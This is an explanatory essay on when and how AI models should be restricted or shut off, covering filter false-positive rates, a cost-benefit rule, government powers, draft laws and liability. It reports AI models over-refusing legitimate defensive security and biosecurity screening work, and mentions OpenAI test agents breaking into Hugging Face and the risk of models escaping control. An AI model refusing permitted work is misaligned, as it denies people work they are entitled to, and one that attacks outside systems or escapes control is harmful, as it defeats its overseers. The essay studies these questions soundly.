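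The most useful figure for a targeted restriction is how often a filter blocks harmless requests. *PGuard* (2026) tested several versions of a new filter, which on average blocked between 3.7 and 5.1 percent of text requests in ordinary harmless traffic. On test sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous, most versions blocked about 14 or 15 percent.

When dangerous requests are rare, even a filter that wrongly flags only 4 percent of harmless requests will flag far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. If, hypothetically, one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the filter would flag about 400 harmless requests for each dangerous one it caught. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the flagged requests are handled. A user who gets a slightly weaker answer a few seconds later is barely affected, but a refusal in the middle of a long automated task may ruin the whole task.

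Difficult work triggered Fable 5's filters more often. On Terminal-Bench, a set of hard computing tasks based on real ones, about one run in five fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal, according to Hua. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points there, largely because of these fallbacks, which gave users the older model when they were paying for the better one.

The filter that Anthropic added to get the government's order lifted made this worse. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flagged routine coding and debugging more often.

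### Defenders and patients

Filters most affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 real requests from a national competition in which American college students defend computer networks. When a request contained words an attacker might use, models refused it 2.72 times as often as a neutral request with the same meaning. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help strengthening a system against attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyze malicious software.

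A filter that reacts to words may stop a defender's software but only delay an attacker, because students and criminals can rephrase a blocked question, while an automated defense system often cannot. Campbell and colleagues want models to consider what the user intends and has permission to do, which is harder because attackers lie about both.

*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models were asked to screen 200 biological sequences for danger. Half were harmless and half were stand-ins for toxins, which are the ones a screener most needs to examine. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of the harmless sequences and 57 of the toxin stand-ins. Opus 4.8 refused 18 harmless sequences and 71 stand-ins. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, refused none, and neither did DeepSeek's v4-flash, a Chinese model. A laboratory using these models to check its orders would have had more sequences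 screened by the ones with fewer safeguards.

The June order also cut off Mythos 5 for organizations that were using it to find and fix flaws in important software. Some American organizations regained access after the government approved them on June 26, but others, including partners abroad, waited longer. Hua's figures leave out this loss because a flaw missed in those weeks leaves no record until an attacker uses it.

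The losses in medicine are less certain. Until August, Fable 5's broad biology filter sent questions about symptoms and lab results to a weaker Claude model, so patients lost only the difference between the two models' answers, which Anthropic did not estimate. Drug researchers lose more, because the filter still blocks much of their work. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. A model that cannot discuss toxins cannot help much with the next such drug, and delaying a medicine by a year could do far more harm than anything in the coding studies.

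### Revenue, trust and backup plans

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), or roughly $630 million a week. The suspension put only part of that revenue at risk because the company's other models stayed available.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) roughly estimates how much business moved, using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's traffic there fell by about 5 percent between the week of Fable 5's release and the last full week of June. If all of Anthropic's revenue had fallen in proportion, the company would have lost about $34 million a week. This estimate is probably too high, because OpenRouter's customers can change models more easily than most, and release week was unusually busy.

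Lost revenue also overstates the cost to society. When a customer moves to a rival, the rival gains most of what Anthropic loses. Society loses only to the extent that the customer gets a worse or more expensive service. But the developer bears the whole loss, so it may resist a restriction that would be worthwhile for everyone else.

Trust is harder to measure. Anthropic lost some of it by initially hiding some of Fable 5's limits, including one on AI research (Fortune, 2026). In an explanation quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company said that users can probe a visible limit for weaknesses, so it has to be sturdy, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic concluded that hiding the limit had been "the wrong tradeoff". When a limit is hidden, users can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the model or from the limit.

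The suspension also gradually damaged trust. *Quantitative Analysis* found that programmers on two online forums first blamed the government but by early July were angrier at Anthropic. Much of that anger was about price, because subscribers could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance and would soon have to pay extra for it. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* also reports complaints about tighter limits on coding and biology.

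Investors' concern appears to have been mostly temporary. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated that its worst-case forecasts for Anthropic recovered half to three-quarters of their decline once the order ended. Anthropic still warned in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026), but companies list almost every conceivable risk in these documents.

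Customers also had to prepare for the possibility of another restriction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might need to control which employees could reach a restricted model, even through the company's own software. Businesses also had reason to find out where they relied on a single model and to test a replacement. Like maintaining a backup generator, this work costs money every year, whether or not another restriction comes. It reduces the cost of later restrictions and helps legitimate users without helping attackers.

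Advance notice would help users too, but a developer can seldom give as much notice as a utility does. If the developer warned users that a model was about to lose its hacking abilities, attackers would also hear the warning and rush to use them.

### Where users and attackers go

Fable 5's users could switch to another model in minutes, whereas a house on a dead power line has no other grid to connect to. The software company Optimizely told customers of one of its services to enter another model's name and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

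Restricting a model harms users less when they can switch to another one, but it also protects less, because attackers can switch too. The exploit demonstration behind the June order is an extreme case, because Anthropic could reproduce it even with its small model Haiku 4.5.

Some of the alternatives are beyond any developer's control. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out days after the order, with weights anyone could download, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price. GLM models went from almost nothing to 6.7 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in two weeks. The suspension probably contributed to this growth, but a cheap and capable new model would have attracted customers anyway, and GLM gained more traffic than Anthropic lost.

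A restriction on one company's model also loses its effect as competitors catch up. By July 12, only a month after the government's order, Willison (2026) considered OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol clearly in the same class as Fable 5.

Users and attackers do not always find equally good substitutes, however. Hua's programmers lost little because Opus 4.8 could do most of what they wanted. An attacker who needs the best model to break into a well-defended bank would have lost much more, so a restriction can be effective against such attackers while doing little harm to legitimate users. The opposite can also happen, because a criminal can use an open model with its safeguards removed, while contracts and privacy rules may keep a hospital with one approved supplier.

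Substitution matters much less when the danger comes from the developer's own agents. When OpenAI paused its research runs after the Hugging Face break-in, no attacker could take the work elsewhere, and the public lost little beyond somewhat earlier access to future models. The pause also would not make any equally dangerous tests at a rival more likely to go wrong.

### A break-even rule

A restriction is worthwhile if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. In symbols, a developer should restrict a capability for another week when

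*p* × *H* × *a* > *C*

where *p* is the added chance of a disaster if the capability stays on that week, *H* is the size of the disaster in dollars, *a* is the share of that risk the restriction actually averts, and *C* is the week's cost to users. Any loss to the developer that no rival gains belongs in *C* as well.

In a hypothetical example, a model adds a 1-in-1,000 chance each week of a cyberattack that would do $10 billion in damage, an expected harm of $10 million a week. If the developer withdraws the model, 60 percent of that risk moves to other models, so the withdrawal averts at most $4 million of expected harm a week.

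Suppose a million people use the model, and each would lose $6 worth of work a week by switching to the next best. Withdrawing the model would cost them $6 million, which is more than the $4 million in expected harm it would prevent, so it would not be worth it. A developer that ignored substitution would compare the $6 million with the full $10 million and wrongly conclude that it should withdraw the model. For a model with 100 million users, $4 million is four cents a person, so withdrawing a popular model altogether makes sense only if the danger is much greater.

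A restriction can also postpone harm without preventing it. If the attacker waits a week and then does the same damage, *a* is close to zero. The delay helps only if someone uses it, for example to fix the software the attacker was going to exploit.

### When the probability is uncertain

Nobody can know that the weekly chance is 1 in 1,000. If the developer thinks it is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, the average is about 1 in 200, because the higher figure makes up nearly all of it. At that average, the withdrawal would avert about $20 million of expected harm a week, well above the $6 million cost, even though 1 in 1,000 looked like a reasonable middle guess.

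This favors restricting first and investigating quickly, but it doesn't justify keeping the restriction after the investigation ends. If a week of tests shows that the chance is 1 in 10,000, keeping the model off averts only $400,000 in expected harm a week, compared with $40 million if the chance is 1 in 100, and the developer should turn it back on.

The same arithmetic is easy to abuse, since anyone who wants a model shut off can propose a frightening probability. An AI developer has no equivalent of a utility's record of past fires to check the figure against, so it needs a specific reason to take the figure seriously, such as a test result or an attack in progress. It should be equally careful in estimating how much of the risk would move to other models as attackers switched. Even at a 1-in-100 chance, if 95 percent of the risk moved, the withdrawal would avert only $5 million a week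 in expected harm, less than it would cost.

### Narrower limits and joint action

A filter on hacking requests might avert 80 percent as much harm as withdrawing the model while affecting only a tenth of its users. In the example, if the weekly chance is again 1 in 1,000, the filter would avert $3.2 million in harm a week and cost $600,000. It would easily pass the test that withdrawing the whole model fails.

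Joint action changes both sides. Suppose all the leading developers impose the same restriction, and only 20 percent of the risk moves, mostly to open-weight models. Users now have nowhere good to go either, so each affected person loses $20 a week instead of $6. Counting only the first developer's users and the risk from its model, the invented figures are:

| Restriction | Harm averted per week | Cost to users per week | Net benefit |
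|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withdraws its model | $4 million | $6 million | −$2 million |
| One developer filters hacking requests | $3.2 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 million |
| All leading developers withdraw their models | $8 million | $20 million | −$12 million |
| All leading developers filter hacking requests | $6.4 million | $2 million | $4.4 million |

With these numbers, joint action increases both the net benefit of the filter and the net loss from the withdrawal. A joint withdrawal could still be right in an emergency. If the weekly chance of harm rose to 1 in 100, it would avert $80 million in expected harm a week for the same $20 million cost.

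Joint action also removes one of a developer's main reasons to hesitate, because its customers cannot leave for a rival that kept the capability on. But joint action works only while the participating companies have the most capable models. Once a model that anyone can download is good enough for the attack, filters at the leading developers will mostly inconvenience their remaining users.

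## Who can order an AI shutoff and who answers for it

A developer can restrict its own model, a government can order it to, or several developers can agree to restrict their models together. These actors differ in what they know, how fast they can move, what they stand to lose and what the law allows them to do.

| | One developer | A government | Developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Sees its own tests, logs and users, but little of its rivals' | Has secret intelligence and can compare companies, but needs testers or reports to see inside one | Can pool what each has seen, if they trust one another with it |
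| Speed | Minutes to hours | Hours in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Days at best, unless they agreed on terms beforehand |
| Incentives | Loses customers and time to rivals | Takes the blame for a disaster, but pays little for a needless shutoff | Nobody loses ground to the others, but all may profit from holding back |
| Legal authority | Its contracts and its control of the computers | Export controls, court orders and, in Europe, the AI Act | Whatever each could do alone, within antitrust law |

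None of them can recall a model whose weights are already public.

### Developers, alone and together

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A six-week delay would halve a three-month lead. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a more advanced model before using it in research to improve later ones.

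So a developer will sometimes make a real sacrifice without being ordered to. But Anthropic chose the length of both delays and can change them, and a company behind its competitors might not have waited at all. Amodei himself argues that nobody should rely on self-regulation, because one company's defection could put the public at risk.

An agreement among developers would help if they kept to it. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The companies would raise these limits only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that OpenAI's essay includes no government role and no means of enforcement. The heads of the AI companies have also signed a White House accord, but that is voluntary too.

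Antitrust law is another obstacle to agreements between AI companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids led to dangerous buildings. A shared standard for isolating test environments would probably be easier to defend than an agreement on when each company may release a model. A government order imposing the same restriction on every company would avoid most of this difficulty.

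### Powers governments already have

The European Union has the clearest written power to order a shutoff. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, demand that the developer reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it probably would not have covered the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

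The United States has no such statute, yet its government got a model shut off within hours. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain. It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, who might have been needed to fix the problem. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so it had an earlier chance to raise concerns.

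Anthropic called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls without ever explaining them (Zafar, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*). It could do this because Congress has exempted export controls from most of the usual rules on how agencies justify their decisions and how courts review them.

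Export controls are also a poor fit for many of the dangers, because an order against foreign access does not cover an American criminal or an AI agent escaping from a laboratory in San Francisco.

State officials can ask a court to restrain a developer, as California's attorney general has done with OpenAI, but he sued four months after the break-in. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a covered model fully before they began training it. They would also have had to describe when they would shut it down and consider whether doing so might disrupt critical infrastructure. SB 53, which replaced the bill, has no shutdown clause.

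### Three proposals for a power to block

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a federal power to block the release of unsafe AI models. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the government would judge whether a model was unsafe, and that the company could challenge a decision to block it in federal court. A few days later, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) described a power for the commerce secretary to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions. The negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

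Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Politico published in October. It would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before blocking a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

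The two plans differ most in who has to go to court. The Senate version keeps the model off the market while the developer sues, whereas Anthropic's keeps it available while the government sues. If a case takes two weeks, the choice of plan determines who bears the risk during that time.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would also be slow to learn of an emergency. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to Commerce, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that this period begins only when they finish their assessment. The two-and-a-half-day attack on Hugging Face could have ended before the report was due.

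The word "imminent" causes a further problem. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability in Astra, a billion-dollar attack was foreseeable. But the model was not yet on sale and nobody was known to be planning an attack, so a judge might have found that no harm was imminent.

Amodei's November plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), goes much further. It proposes five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. The government could block internal training as well as commercial release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) quotes Amodei's condition that a defined process should prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Parekh thinks the plan comes close to a license to train,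 because an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent.

The power to block internal training matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone could buy access to them. But Amodei has offered principles rather than a bill, and he does not say what level of risk is unacceptable. Most of the argument over Anthropic's October draft was about where to set that level.

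### Too weak, or written by the industry for itself?

The October draft angered many people who want stricter rules. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape.

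Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft would have the judge consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public would suffer without one. A judge would need both figures to apply the break-even rule. Anthropic could reply that the $1 billion threshold already accounts for the danger, but a judge could not tell from the threshold whether the likely damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion.

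Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the draft to existing emergency powers over workplaces and chemicals, and said Anthropic would revise the draft's wording on state laws. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company admitted this wording was "not precise enough".

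In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterward. He accepts that officials could abuse this power, but points out that they have already used it against Fable 5, in an improvised way that damaged trust in American technology. He thinks a formal power with quick access to a court would be better.

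The workplace law that Cimino cited offers a possible compromise. A federal judge can order an employer to remove an imminent danger before hearing the employer's side, but that first order lasts at most five days. An AI law could let Commerce block a model for a few days, then require the department to convince a judge to extend the block. Such a law would have been fast enough for the June order and would have forced the government to give its reasons long before the 19 days were up.

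It is also unclear whether Anthropic's draft would prevent another order like the one in June. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that no other department or agency could suspend a model under the draft, but Cimino says it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, officials who found the court too demanding could go back to export controls.

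Other critics suspect the companies of writing rules that suit them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, makes a milder criticism of the October draft, that a company writing its own rules tends to set requirements it can meet.

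Both complaints could be true of the same law. Constant testing and resident evaluators cost a small challenger proportionally more than they cost Anthropic, and a high threshold might still let a dangerous model through. But the November plan would also let an agency stop Anthropic's own training, which a company would be unlikely to ask for if it only wanted to keep out competitors. Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is a good reason to have someone else write the thresholds, but it doesn't justify dropping them.

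Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised AI legislation. They would still need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### Who pays for a mistaken shutoff

If a developer withdraws a model after a false alarm, its customers can recover very little under their contracts. OpenAI's 2025 terms for individual users limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A programmer who paid $20 a month and lost a $5,000 job could recover at most $240, and probably nothing, because the terms also excluded lost profits. Anthropic's 2025 terms for businesses let it suspend service if it reasonably saw a risk to its systems or if the law required it, and disclaimed liability for the results.

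Courts do not enforce every limit of this kind. In 2025 the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury but can limit them for an ordinary breach. Such a limit would normally still protect a developer that made an honest mistake about a dangerous model. Large customers can negotiate better terms, though guarantees of reliable service usually provide credits toward future bills.

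People without a contract might do even worse. After New York City's 1977 blackout, a grocery chain won damages from the utility Con Edison by proving gross negligence. But the state's highest court refused to let a tenant sue Con Edison over a fall on a dark staircase, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting there. An AI developer could raise the same objection against a patient injured when a hospital lost its AI system, though the hospital might still be liable if it had no backup.

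If the government ordered a mistaken shutoff, the developer could usually tell customers that it had no choice. Suing the government would be difficult, because federal law protects it from damages claims over discretionary policy decisions. Courts have also tended to reject claims that security restrictions on trade are takings of property. A private company that wins a temporary injunction normally has to post a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, but the United States does not.

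The recent proposals instead deal with harm from a model that stays on. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would preserve victims' claims under state law, and Parekh reports Amodei's view that obeying safety rules should not shield a company from liability. As reported, neither these plans nor the Senate's would compensate users for a mistaken block.

There is a good case that the public should compensate customers for losses from a precautionary shutoff, because the shutoff benefits everyone. California's judges applied the same idea of fairness when they made utilities pay for fires. But compensation for all lost business could be enormous, and the losses could be hard to prove. Refunding fees would be simpler, although a customer paying $20 a month would have received only about $13 for the 19 days Fable 5 was unavailable, even if the whole subscription had been useless during that time.

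### Too few withdrawals, too many filters

Utilities have reason to cut the power too often because they seldom pay for outages, and AI developers' contracts similarly protect them. But developers face competition, and how much it deters them from restricting a model depends on how many customers they would lose.

In an invented example, a developer expects to pay a quarter of any harm its model causes, because victims cannot always prove their claims or collect. It considers two restrictions, each for one week:

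| | Withdraw the model | Block all virology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted | $20 million | $1 million |
| Cost to users | $6 million | $3 million |
| Damages the developer expects to avoid | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Profit it loses, mostly to rivals | $30 million | $100,000 |

Withdrawing the model would benefit society but lose the developer $25 million. The developer would gain $150,000 from blocking virology, even though the block would do more harm than good. Liability without payment for interruptions could therefore lead to too few withdrawals and too many filters on subjects that matter to a small number of customers.

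The record loosely fits this pattern. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests too soon in July, and Fable 5 launched with an overly broad biology filter. But fear of lawsuits may have had little to do with either decision. OpenAI and Fable 5's developer have also voluntarily paused valuable training. Parekh reports that OpenAI did so again in September with its most capable models.

Making developers pay for every interruption would reduce excessive filtering but make withdrawals even rarer. It would also raise the concern in the Gantner ruling that fear of damages might distort a safety decision. Higher liability for the harm itself would give developers more reason to withdraw capabilities, but also more reason to filter. A better remedy for excessive filters is to give specialists a quick way to get verified access, which costs the developer little and doesn't require it to weaken its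 safeguards against everyone else.

Government officials have different incentives, because they lose no customers and pay no damages, and voters would blame them more for a catastrophe than for a few weeks without one model. They might therefore order too many shutoffs, especially of models from a company the administration dislikes. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the June order, which is one reason the company wants a judge involved. But an administration that sees AI as a race with China might hesitate to stop any American model.

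### Which utility rules could transfer

**Published thresholds** would be useful for capability tests. Before testing, a developer could announce which result would delay a release and how well its safeguards would then have to perform. OpenAI did not do this with Astra. A developer could not publish the exact signals its misuse filters look for, because attackers would learn to avoid them. The decision also should not depend on a threshold alone. Even PG&E uses its score alongside other evidence, and an AI test score is a cruder measure than wind speed and usually comes from a test run by the developer.

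AI developers could easily copy PG&E's use of a **named decider**, the Officer-in-Charge. A developer could tell its regulator which executive may stop a run or withdraw a model at any hour. That executive should have a deputy and no bonus tied to the release date. Anthropic's draft would do something similar for the government by giving the task to one department and one court. This would make it clear whom to blame, but would leave nobody else to act if the department failed to.

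**Notice to critical users** would require a register of them, like the ones utilities keep of customers with medical equipment. Developers may not know which hospitals or emergency services depend on a model, because they sell through cloud companies and other software. AI also has no equivalent of the grid operator, which utilities can consult about how a shutoff would affect other areas. A regulator could begin by requiring critical services to report which models they use and what they would do without them.

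Even with a register, the developer might have to give users little advance notice, since a warning could also alert attackers. It could instead move registered users to a weaker model when the shutoff starts, or let the most important ones keep access under closer monitoring. If the danger comes from the developer's own test agents, there may be no outside users to warn.

**Reports after each event** would fill a larger gap. Neither Anthropic's summer training pauses nor the June order came with the kind of prompt report that California requires of utilities. A useful report would give the time of the decision, the person who made it, the evidence, the number of users affected and the condition for restoring access. Government orders should be reported as well as company decisions. A developer that considers a shutoff and decides against it should also record why, because otherwise a regulator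 would see only the harm from shutoffs that happened.

**Penalties for poor execution** could follow the example of PG&E, which was penalized for giving poor notice of its 2019 shutoffs, not for the outages themselves. A regulator could fine a developer that ignored its register, gave users false information or had no tested fallback. This would encourage developers to prepare without making executives afraid to order a shutoff. Fining the government makes little sense, so a court or an inspector general would have to review the government's mistakes.

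### When the threat is secret

PG&E reveals nothing sensitive by publishing its forecast, since everyone can see a windstorm. But a report explaining how a model found a flaw in banking software, or how someone got past the model's safeguards, could help the next attacker. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their cryptography methods secret for this reason.

If the evidence for a shutoff is secret, the government cannot fully explain the order in public, but it can still follow most of the procedure. It can tell the public that a shutoff happened, who ordered it and when a review is due, while a judge or a cleared evaluator reads the evidence in private. American courts already examine classified material this way. The developer needs to know more than the public does, because it cannot fix the problem, warn the right customers or show that the order was mistaken if the government will not tell it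 which danger led to the order.

The secrecy should also be temporary. Once software companies have repaired a flaw, there is little reason to hide it, and the government or developer could publish the rest of the report. Replacing weak cryptography may take years, so a regulator would have to decide at fixed intervals whether the secrecy was still necessary. Otherwise an official could hide a mistake indefinitely by calling the evidence too dangerous to release.
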